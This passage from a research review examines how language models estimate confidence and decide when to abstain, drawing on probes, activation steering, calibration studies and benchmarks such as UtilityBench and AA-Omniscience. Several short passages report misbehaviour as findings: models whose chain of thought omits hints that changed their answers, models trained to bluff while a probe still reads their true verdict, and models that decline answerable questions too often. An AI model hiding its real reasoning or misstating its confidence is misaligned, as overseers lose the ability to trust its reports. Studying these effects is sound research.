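Training and filtering can also work together. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL to withhold some of its answers. On two of the three question sets, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, and on the third they were about equal. TruthRL may therefore have learned something useful that a filter on an accuracy-trained model doesn't capture. However, the probe can only lower TruthRL's coverage, because there is no answer to recover when TruthRL declines a question.

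A model that declines by itself also has practical advantages. It needs no extra samples, no marked answers after training and no separate program to maintain. It can also explain what is missing from a question, as Abstain-R1 does, whereas a filter's score only shows that something may be wrong. On competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained to decline scored better than a cutoff on stated confidence. However, that comparison used a different kind of estimator from TAPS, and nobody has yet tested TAPS on the same problems.

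### Stopping in mid-reasoning

A filter that waits for the final answer can't save the computation used to write it. A reasoning model can waste thousands of tokens this way, since wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, instead check at every token whether the solution is still worth finishing.

They use a probe that reads the model's activations as it writes. To train it, they collect finished solutions and label every point in a solution with its final outcome, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The probe thereby learns to estimate

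$$V_t = P(\text{final answer right} \mid \text{question and text so far})$$

If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0 and declining is worth d, the model stops and declines as soon as the estimate of V_t, the chance of success, falls below d. With d = 0.3, it continues a solution that starts with a 60% chance of success, but stops if a bad substitution cuts that chance to 20%.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, this rule never scores worse on average than finishing every solution or deciding before the first token. It can lose to a rule that decides at a later fixed point, because a solution that looks poor may still turn out to be right. Suppose d is 0.3 and V_t is 0.25, but the next line will settle whether the answer is right. Stopping now scores 0.3. Writing one more line and then deciding scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475 on average.

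The researchers tested the rule on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. The comparison methods decided whether to decline either before the model wrote anything or after 100 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the 10% of problems left after each method declined the other 90%.

| Model | No declining | Best comparison method | Checking at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |
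| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |

Checking throughout probably works better because a solution has to stay above the cutoff from beginning to end, and many errors appear only late in the reasoning. The gains were smaller on easier school problems, where both models got nearly 90% right. On average, the model stopped in the first half of the solution. When it declined 90% of problems, the rule saved 92–95% as many tokens as a probe that declined before the model wrote anything.

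None of the comparison methods read the finished solution. A filter that does, like the one in TAPS, would have more information and might be more accurate, but it would save no tokens. The experiments also chose the cutoff to decline a given share of problems, which requires only a good ranking. A developer who sets d from the actual value of declining needs calibrated estimates, and Davidov and colleagues found that calibration could be improved.

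Their probe did carry over to new problems. When trained on school mathematics and tested on OlympiadBench, it was nearly as accurate as one trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse but still beat every comparison method. This is more encouraging than what Farquhar and colleagues found for factual questions, but both sets were mathematics, so the probe wasn't tested on a new kind of task.

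## What does a model's stated confidence actually track?

Training a model to report its confidence and filtering its answers from outside both rely on a signal that correlates with whether an answer is correct. The signal can do this without any knowledge of which answers are correct. For example, agreement between repeated answers can identify many correct answers but miss mistakes that the model repeats.

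### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the predictions followed. The models had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and took multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. With fixed options, the researchers could calculate two quantities from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Its accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option. Its consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are:

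$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

H is the entropy of the probabilities, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 when one option gets all the probability and 0 when the options share it equally.

Each model learned to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. The researchers trained a probe on the model's last layer to make this prediction, while also making small adjustments to the model. On subjects left out of training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 when the researchers asked for a percentage before training. Some of that rise may come from switching from a written percentage to a probe. The adjusted models could no longer answer questions, so the experiment shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may differ from what a chatbot reports alongside its answer.

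Whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions for new medical subjects correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. After training on arithmetic, its predictions for new arithmetic correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, with results for science resembling those for medicine.

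Yax and colleagues attribute the split to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. The medical test included ophthalmology, which has less in common with the other medical subjects. When the arithmetic-trained models took the science and medicine tests, their predictions followed consistency instead.

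Early in training, the models learned to make their stated confidence follow the consistency of their answers. Later they learned how accurate they were on particular training questions, but in science and medicine this didn't carry over to new subjects. A model can use consistency on any question, because consistency depends only on the model's own probabilities.

The evidence that confidence follows accuracy on familiar material is weaker than the evidence that it follows consistency. Only the arithmetic test set clearly showed the link with accuracy, and that link largely disappeared when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the model. The link with consistency remained, so it is unlikely that the probe was just copying the option probabilities, which are easiest to read at the last layer.

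### Why a repeated error stays hidden

Suppose a model must choose the hottest planet from four options. The right answer is Venus, but the model might have picked up the common belief that it is Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun. The table compares this repeated error with a case where the model knows the answer and one where it is guessing.

| Case | Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
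|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% on the right one, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Repeats an error | 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Guesses | 25% on each | 0.25 | 0 |

Consistency is identical in the first two rows, so a confidence figure based on it must be too. That figure is also higher for the repeated error than for the guess, although the guess is right 25 times as often.

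Qwen3.5-9B showed this pattern on medical questions. Its predictions were close to its accuracy on questions it nearly always got right, but far too high on many that it nearly always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of pure guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions was lower. To predict 1%, a model would need some sign that its chosen option was wrong, and it would probably have chosen a different option if it had one. However, a model could learn from its track record that it usually fails on a certain kind of question, without knowing any of the answers.

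Training text contains falsehoods, and a model can learn a false statement as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be unable to detect such errors. Semantic entropy also fails to detect them. People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) in which people's confidence about perception followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

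Consistency is still a useful signal. It had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical subjects, and most errors on a typical test may well be of the scattered kind. Relying on it is risky in subjects where misconceptions are common.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A number that a probe extracts might not influence the model's behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for this influence in four phases. They used 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four options each, and four models that answered without written reasoning.

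In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They took both measurements before mentioning that the models could decline, so that option could not have influenced the results.

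The second phase added a fifth option, declining, with a warning that some questions might have no right answer among the options, although every question had one. GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would decline far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easy it was to find relevant facts on Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%.

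The table gives results for all four models. The share of given answers that were right is calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers, and the last column comes from the fourth phase.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined when it could | Right, as a share of answers given | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69% | 1.80 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71% | 1.49 |
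| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 77% | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57% | 0.66 |

A model can use its confidence to decide when to decline and still decide poorly. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, but the accuracy of its remaining answers rose by only about five points. Assuming its other choices would have stayed the same, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right, so declining removed more correct answers than errors.

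In the third phase, the researchers changed the model's internal state directly, a technique called activation steering. They used Gemma 3 27B because its activations are open to inspection. They averaged the activations from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to declining, did the same for 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted one average from the other. Then they added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined about 28% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

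This phase supports a causal claim that the second phase could not. A correlation between low confidence and declining to answer might have another cause. For example, obscure topics might lower confidence and separately trigger a habit of declining. Steering changes the model's activations but not the question, the prompt or the weights, so the change in behaviour must come from the activations.

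It is less certain that the pattern represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built it from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so it may partly represent the tendency to decline. They estimate that 67% of the effect came through a shift in confidence, but they measured that shift partly by the probability of declining, which also determines whether the model declines.

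*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author, largely avoids this problem. Kumaran built a steering pattern for Gemma 4 31B from high and low confidence ratings the model gave before it had the option to decline. He then removed the part that overlapped with a similar pattern for token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence with the remainder still made it decline more often.

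### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they declined.

The researchers then estimated how many points of threshold one point of confidence offsets (last column of the table). A model that simply compared its confidence with the threshold would have a value of 1. Gemma's value was 0.66, so it gave its own confidence too little weight. If its confidence rose from 60% to 90%, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline rose by about 20 points instead of 30. At 80% confidence, that threshold was about 54%, so Gemma would usually decline if told to answer when more than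 60% sure.

GPT-4o gave its confidence too much weight but also had a strong general tendency to decline. When it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction. At the same confidence, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 76%.

Gemma's figure depends on the wording of the prompt. Gemma rarely declined with the prompt that worked for the other models. The researchers therefore tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. So a developer can't assume that a model with usable confidence will apply a threshold properly.

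The researchers also found no evidence that the decision to decline drew on hidden knowledge of the right answer. A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probabilities. After the researchers accounted for the two confidence measures, the information about correctness in the activations did not help predict when Gemma would decline.

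### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

The follow-up paper suggests that stated confidence may reflect something other than accuracy or consistency. Kumaran had eight models, four of them reasoning models, answer questions and rate their confidence, and told each model only afterwards that it could withdraw its answer. Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would keep its answer than of whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

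This difference alone doesn't prove much, because if a model withdraws every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict withdrawals perfectly, however badly they predict errors. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted withdrawals, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The test is less convincing for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of thought.

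This result complicates the idea that stated confidence only measures consistency. On a multiple-choice question, the chosen option's probability is high when the model's probabilities are concentrated, so it measures nearly the same thing as consistency. If the part of stated confidence that this probability doesn't explain still predicts when the model withdraws its answer, then stated confidence also reflects a tendency to keep the answer, which neither consistency nor accuracy explains.

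The two findings are compatible because the experiments obtained their confidence figures differently. Yax and colleagues trained a predictor to match measured accuracy, and consistency may be the best clue to accuracy that works on every subject. Kumaran tested released models as they were, and those models' stated confidence could reflect any habit that training had rewarded, including a general willingness to commit to answers.

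Other work also finds a gap between a model's stated confidence and the information in its activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a study in which probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. It also reports that Miao and Ungar found separate internal directions for calibration and stated confidence, at right angles. This is encouraging for training, because the model already contains a better signal that its stated confidence could be trained to match. These results don't show that this signal can detect repeated errors.

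### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. Just before a model starts writing, every possible next token has a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin a phrase such as "Don't know". A positive difference means the model is about to answer. Each score is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could calculate how much each component pushed towards answering or declining.

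To find the components that matter, they put an adjustable gate on each one and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. The components whose gates resisted the pressure formed the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all components across ten models.

The circuit had a similar pattern in every model. Components that promote answering tended to act earlier, and their effect built up through most of the layers. Components that promote declining tended to come later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. When the researchers amplified the late components up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. But the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, so amplification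 mostly made the models more cautious whether or not a question was answerable.

A small classifier that used the separate contributions of the circuit's components worked better than amplifying the circuit. It made the right decision for 81.4% of questions, compared with about 69% for the model's own preference, and cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

These results, like those of Kumaran and colleagues, show that changing a small part of the model's internal state changes whether it declines, and that this state contains information the model's visible behaviour doesn't fully reflect. The models that Bottman and Oblomkov trained into bluffing were a more extreme case, since a probe could still read the true verdict.

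The agreement doesn't extend to ordinary mistakes, because Nguyen and colleagues studied only whether a question could be answered. Every question in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments had a right answer, which the model might not know. A missing document or an impossible premise can leave evidence in the question, but a model's false belief about the hottest planet does not. That evidence may be why the circuit classifier also beat the models' own decisions on two new sets of questions. The circuit may explain why a model answers a question that has no answer, but it doesn't explain why the model is sure of a wrong answer to a question that has a right one.

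### Does the written reasoning explain the number?

A reasoning model can write a paragraph about its doubts before it gives a confidence figure. Even a plausible paragraph can leave out the real cause of the figure, so readers who take it as an explanation may be misled.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and tested whether models mentioned them in their chain of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The study didn't test stated confidence, but one could do so in the same way, by adding a remark that raises the stated figure and checking whether the written analysis mentions it.

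A model's stated confidence may be partly determined before the model writes about it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B forms a confidence signal at the line break just after its answer. Because the model processes text from left to right, this signal can't depend on a request for confidence that comes later. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Their main experiments suppressed written reasoning, so they don't show how much a long analysis could alter this early signal.

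A model's written reasoning somewhat influences its stated confidence, as Yoon and colleagues' experiment with edited chains of thought showed. But the RLCR model stayed fairly well calibrated on familiar questions without its written analysis, so the reasoning can affect that confidence without fully explaining it.

Reasoning can also raise a model's confidence in ways that have little to do with evidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, a chain of thought raised the probability of the answer's tokens on average. It attributes the rise to the model committing to an answer that its reasoning had already implied. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may reflect patterns in the training data, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning.

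Even a faithful chain of thought helps only when people can read it, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What to expect on unfamiliar questions

If a model's stated confidence tracked whether an answer was right, it would be lower for wrong answers even when the model gave the same answer every time, and training on one subject would teach a skill that carried over to others. If confidence mainly reflects how often the model repeats an answer, that skill should carry over only to the extent that consistent answers are right in the new subject.

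Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions the same way each time and varies its answers to the other 40. In a familiar subject, 57 of the 60 consistent answers are right, and the model has learned to give them a confidence of 95%. In a new subject, it again gives 60 consistent answers at 95% confidence, but only 39 are right because misconceptions about the subject are common. A filter with a 90% confidence cutoff passes 60 answers in both subjects. These include 3 errors in the familiar subject and 21 in the new one, a difference that can't be detected from the confidence figures.

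For short factual questions answered without written reasoning, the evidence suggests that the signal that carries over to new questions is how consistently the model answers. Even where the models had learned how accurate they were on particular questions, that knowledge applied only to questions close to the training material. RLCR's results are at least compatible with this. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model's confidence ranked answers about as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, but it was much less well calibrated on the unfamiliar ones.

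Yax and colleagues didn't test larger models or reasoning models, which could do better. Reasoning might expose a repeated error by leading the model to recall something else it has learned. A model that first picks Mercury as the hottest planet may recall that Venus's thick atmosphere traps heat, and start giving different answers on different attempts. Its confidence would then fall for a good reason, even if it still tracked only consistency. But if every attempt built a similar argument for Mercury, confidence in the wrong answer could rise.

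A direct test would keep only the questions that a model answers identically in, say, 20 attempts, and measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within that group. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that confidence adds no information beyond consistency. A clearly higher value on new subjects would be evidence of something closer to self-knowledge. Until a model passes such a test, a developer moving it to a new subject has to check a batch of its most confident answers against an outside source, because the errors it repeats will be among them.

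## Do released models take the cost of being wrong into account?

Anyone with access to a commercial model can test whether it becomes more cautious when a mistake would be more serious, even though outsiders can't retrain it as researchers have retrained small open models. Testers can state in the prompt how serious a mistake would be, or they can leave this out and ask questions on which some mistakes would plainly do more harm than others.

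### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four released reasoning models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. SimpleQA's creators intended it to test whether models "know what they know", according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

The researchers first asked each question by itself. They then added a scoring rule to the prompt, with full credit for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for declining. These rules are equivalent to giving one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. To score best, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than the credit for declining. Each model answered every version of each question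 twice. It isn't certain which OpenAI model was tested, because *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to the study's code, lists GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5.

Kalai and colleagues found that, in all but one case, the models declined more often as the credit for declining rose. The table shows how much this helped when a wrong answer loses 1 point. The last two columns add the check described earlier, in which the model declines when two answers disagree.

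| Model | Question alone | Penalty stated | Check only | Penalty stated and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, though it helped Gemini 3 Pro only slightly. The check worked better than stating the penalty for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and about as well for the other two. So a disagreement between two answers was a usable warning, and stating the penalty alone didn't get the models to make full use of such warnings.

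At the heavier penalties, all four models scored below zero without the check. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. Gemini 3 Pro came close to that level with no instructions, getting 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong. If it had declined five of the 28 questions per hundred that it got wrong, and none that it got right, it would have scored above zero. It still scored below zero when told the penalty.

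Claude Opus 4.5 was more cautious and declined about a third of the questions even when the prompt had no scoring rule. When it was told to always give its best guess, the share of all questions it got right rose from 37% to 46%. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, it correctly answered about 27% of the questions it had declined, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer. It therefore tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right, although it still gave too many wrong answers for the heavier penalties.

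### A different cost for every question

Users rarely state the penalty for a wrong answer, so they may expect a chatbot to work out that a wrong medication dose is worse than a wrong answer to a practice algebra problem. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty, hidden from the models, and tested whether 20 released models chose sensibly between answering and declining.

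Half the questions have an answer and come from 17 existing test sets in medicine, law, programming and other subjects. The other half come from AbstentionBench and should be refused, for example because they contain a false premise or leave out essential information. Correcting the premise or asking for the missing information counts as a refusal.

A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses L, the cost assigned to that question. Declining earns 1 point if the question has no answer. If it does have one, declining loses C, because the user must then take the question to customer support or another system. For a question that has an answer, with a chance p of getting it right, the answering threshold follows as before, with declining scored at −C:

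$$p - (1-p)L \ge -C, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \ge \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

Lei and colleagues set C at 2. When L is 9, the threshold is therefore 70%, whereas it would be 90% if needless refusals carried no penalty. When L is 2 or less, as it is for half the questions in the benchmark, the threshold is zero or below, so even a wild guess is no worse than declining.

This rule assumes the model knows that the question has an answer. A mild doubt about that should make the model much more careful. If it sees a 20% chance that the question has no answer, declining scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 on average, and with L = 9 the threshold for answering rises to 76%. An answer can be right only if the question has one, so to reach that threshold the model would have to be 95% sure of its answer, assuming one exists.

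Lei and colleagues prove that applying a fixed penalty to each needless refusal leads to the same decisions as capping the total number of needless refusals, as a support team with limited staff would need to do. The ranking of the 20 models changed little for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially from 16 upwards, where the scoring favours models that attempt more questions.

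### Estimating the harm

Lei and colleagues had language models estimate the costs by comparing questions. A judge model read four questions at a time, imagined an ordinary adult relying on a wrong answer to each, and picked the questions where the harm would be greatest and least. The researchers collected judgements on 18,750 sets of four and fitted a statistical model that gives each question i a severity ηᵢ. They then converted severity into cost:

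$$L_i = 2\exp\bigl(\eta_i - \text{median}(\eta)\bigr)$$

The costs run from 0.07 to about 105, with a median of 2 and a mean of 5.1. The comparisons determine only the ratios between costs, so Lei and colleagues had to choose the median. They chose 2 based on research in which people gave a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. With a median of 6, the threshold for a question of middling severity would be 57% instead of zero.

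As a check, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the models' ranking. That is good enough to separate serious errors from trivial ones in general, but the two rankings can still differ considerably on a particular question.

Six of the seven judge models were also among the 20 that Lei and colleagues tested, which might favour models that rate danger as the judges do. This overlap doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, because Google's Gemini Flash models took the top three places and no Google model was a judge.

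### More right answers, slightly lower utility

The benchmark's score, UtilityAUC, is based on the average number of points per question when a model's most confident responses are kept and the rest are replaced with refusals. That figure is averaged over every possible cut-off and rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best. In the main comparison, the only confidence signal was whether the model answered or declined. The models ran with reasoning turned off and a short hint about refusing in the prompt.

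The first two columns of figures below cover questions that have an answer, and the third covers questions the model should refuse to answer. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Answered when it should have declined | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 16% | 8% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 18% | 13% | 0.813 |
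| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 18% | 18% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 25% | 20% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 22% | 38% | 0.730 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 31% | 24% | 0.668 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.97% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.83% for the older GPT-5. It also gave fewer wrong answers on those questions and needlessly declined only about 3% of them, compared with 14% for GPT-5. But its UtilityAUC was slightly lower (0.7298 against 0.7346). Unless its mistakes on answerable questions were much more serious than GPT-5's, the lower score came entirely from the questions that models should decline, which it answered nearly twice as often as GPT-5.

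The comparison therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Half of the questions in UtilityBench call for a refusal, surely a far larger share than in ordinary use. If faulty questions were rare, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score higher than GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer was also a problem in high-stakes subjects, where it lost more points relative to Gemini 3.6 Flash than it gained in low-stakes ones.

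A model can get better at declining without getting fewer answers right. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5 by 11 percentage points on the answerable questions and by 7 on the unanswerable ones.

### Turning on reasoning

Lei and colleagues reran four of the models with reasoning turned on. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then the result with it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the second result uses the highest of three reasoning settings.

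| Model | Right on answerable questions | Declined when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61% → 77% | 79% → 63% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% → 76% | 86% → 68% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 68% → 75% | 85% → 76% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% → 74% | 82% → 58% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

Reasoning raised accuracy and lowered correct refusals in every model. Utility rose for one model, stayed about level for two and fell for the fourth. The published rates imply that GPT-5.6 Luna's wrong answers to answerable questions fell from 27% to 19%, so reasoning made it more reliable on those questions. MiMo V2.5 gave wrong answers to about 21% of answerable questions with or without reasoning, but the share of faulty questions it answered rose from 18% to 42% with reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same at the lowest reasoning setting as at the highest.

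The hint about refusing made a bigger difference. Without it, the same four models answered more than 70% of all questions, although only half have an answer. Adding it raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13. Lei and colleagues also tried telling the models to assess the risk of each question before answering. This worked better than the hint for DeepSeek V4 Flash but worse for the other three, and it barely helped Qwen3.7 Plus.

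They suggest that models have trouble estimating the cost of an error from a single question. That fits how they collected the costs, since Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, which served as judges, could evidently compare the harm from several errors side by side. It is also possible that the models recognise a dangerous question but don't change their decision to answer it.

### Confidence the decision leaves out

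Scoring a response only as an answer or a refusal ignores the difference between a confident answer and a hesitant one. On 3,000 of the questions, Lei and colleagues asked five models for a confidence figure and used it to rank their responses. The responses were unchanged, but UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 to 0.04 when the prompt included the hint and by about 0.06 when it didn't. The main comparison therefore understates how well these models could perform if a developer could adjust a confidence cut-off.

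In two small models whose token probabilities were accessible, those probabilities also improved the ranking, and they improved it more when the prompt asked for a confidence figure. Agreement among five sampled answers hardly improved the ranking and sometimes made it worse. This may be because a model can invent the same missing detail every time it is given a faulty question.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

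UtilityBench didn't include the newest models, but a public leaderboard does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions in six areas, including health and law. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one (a penalty of 1) and gives nothing for declining. The score ranges from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company that runs *AA-Omniscience*, now publishes a revised version, v1.1, without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this version, with 79% of questions right and a score of 67. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%.

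The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

For Claude Fable 5.2 this is roughly 12/21, or 57%, although only about 13% of its full answers were wrong. The rate measures what a model does when it can't answer correctly, and doesn't reflect how often that happens. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the three lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%.

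The main score is also limited because it fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point. If the penalty were 3 points, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would still score about 79 − 36 = 43, but at 9 points they would score about −29. A model told about the heavier penalty might decline more often, but the leaderboard doesn't test that.

Recent releases have improved unevenly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. That implies at least 45% fewer wrong answers. UtilityBench found no such improvement between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it tested faulty questions rather than factual ones. Anthropic's models have gained more from greater knowledge. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination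 rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because the model answers more often when it is unsure.

These figures are not fully comparable, because the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 predate the revised question set. Claude Fable 5 also handed 9% of the questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, so its score reflects both models. There is little sign that developers have trained on the answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) made 600 of the original questions public, but across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions in the revised set differ by only 0.2 points.

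### What developers report

Developers report refusals in different ways. OpenAI published the shares of SimpleQA questions that its GPT-5 models answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, so readers can apply any penalty for wrong answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a net score of right answers minus wrong ones. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of the common practice of presenting SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result, which the test's creators had not intended.

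OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer below a right answer and above a wrong one, but they don't put numbers on the differences. A net score does put numbers on them, by treating every error as equally bad. A hospital couldn't learn from either how the model would behave if a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good.

Calibration figures don't show whether a model takes the cost of being wrong into account either. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that developers often cite, reports calibration error as well as accuracy. But a model that is never right can still be perfectly calibrated if it reports zero confidence in every answer, as one model did when it gave up in Damani and colleagues' guessing game.

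### Medical questions

In 2025, Griot and colleagues tested twelve models on multiple-choice medical questions, including some with no correct option. The models often answered these confidently anyway. Those models are several generations old, but UtilityBench offers newer evidence that models still answer faulty questions, at least when reasoning is off or the model is inclined to answer.

UtilityBench's 15,000 questions include 500 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that each contain the relevant facts and have one accepted answer. A patient, however, may leave out a symptom or a drug they are taking, and the model must detect the omission before it can judge its answer. UtilityBench also sets its costs for an ordinary adult who relies on whatever the model says. A wrong dose would probably do less harm if a pharmacist checked it first, so the right confidence threshold for answering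 depends on both the reader and the subject.

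## Do confidence estimates hold up in tasks with many steps?

Researchers call a language model an agent when it carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running code or placing an order. An agent's mistake takes effect at once, whereas a wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. Some mistakes, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, are hard to undo, and a filter applied to the finished work is too late to prevent them. Often nobody can tell whether the work is right until the end, because a sensible-looking step may belong to a plan that can't succeed. Unlike a model answering a quiz question, an agent can also open another file, run a test or ask a person before it goes on.

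### From steps to whole tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps and all of them must succeed. If each step is 98% reliable and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task correctly is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

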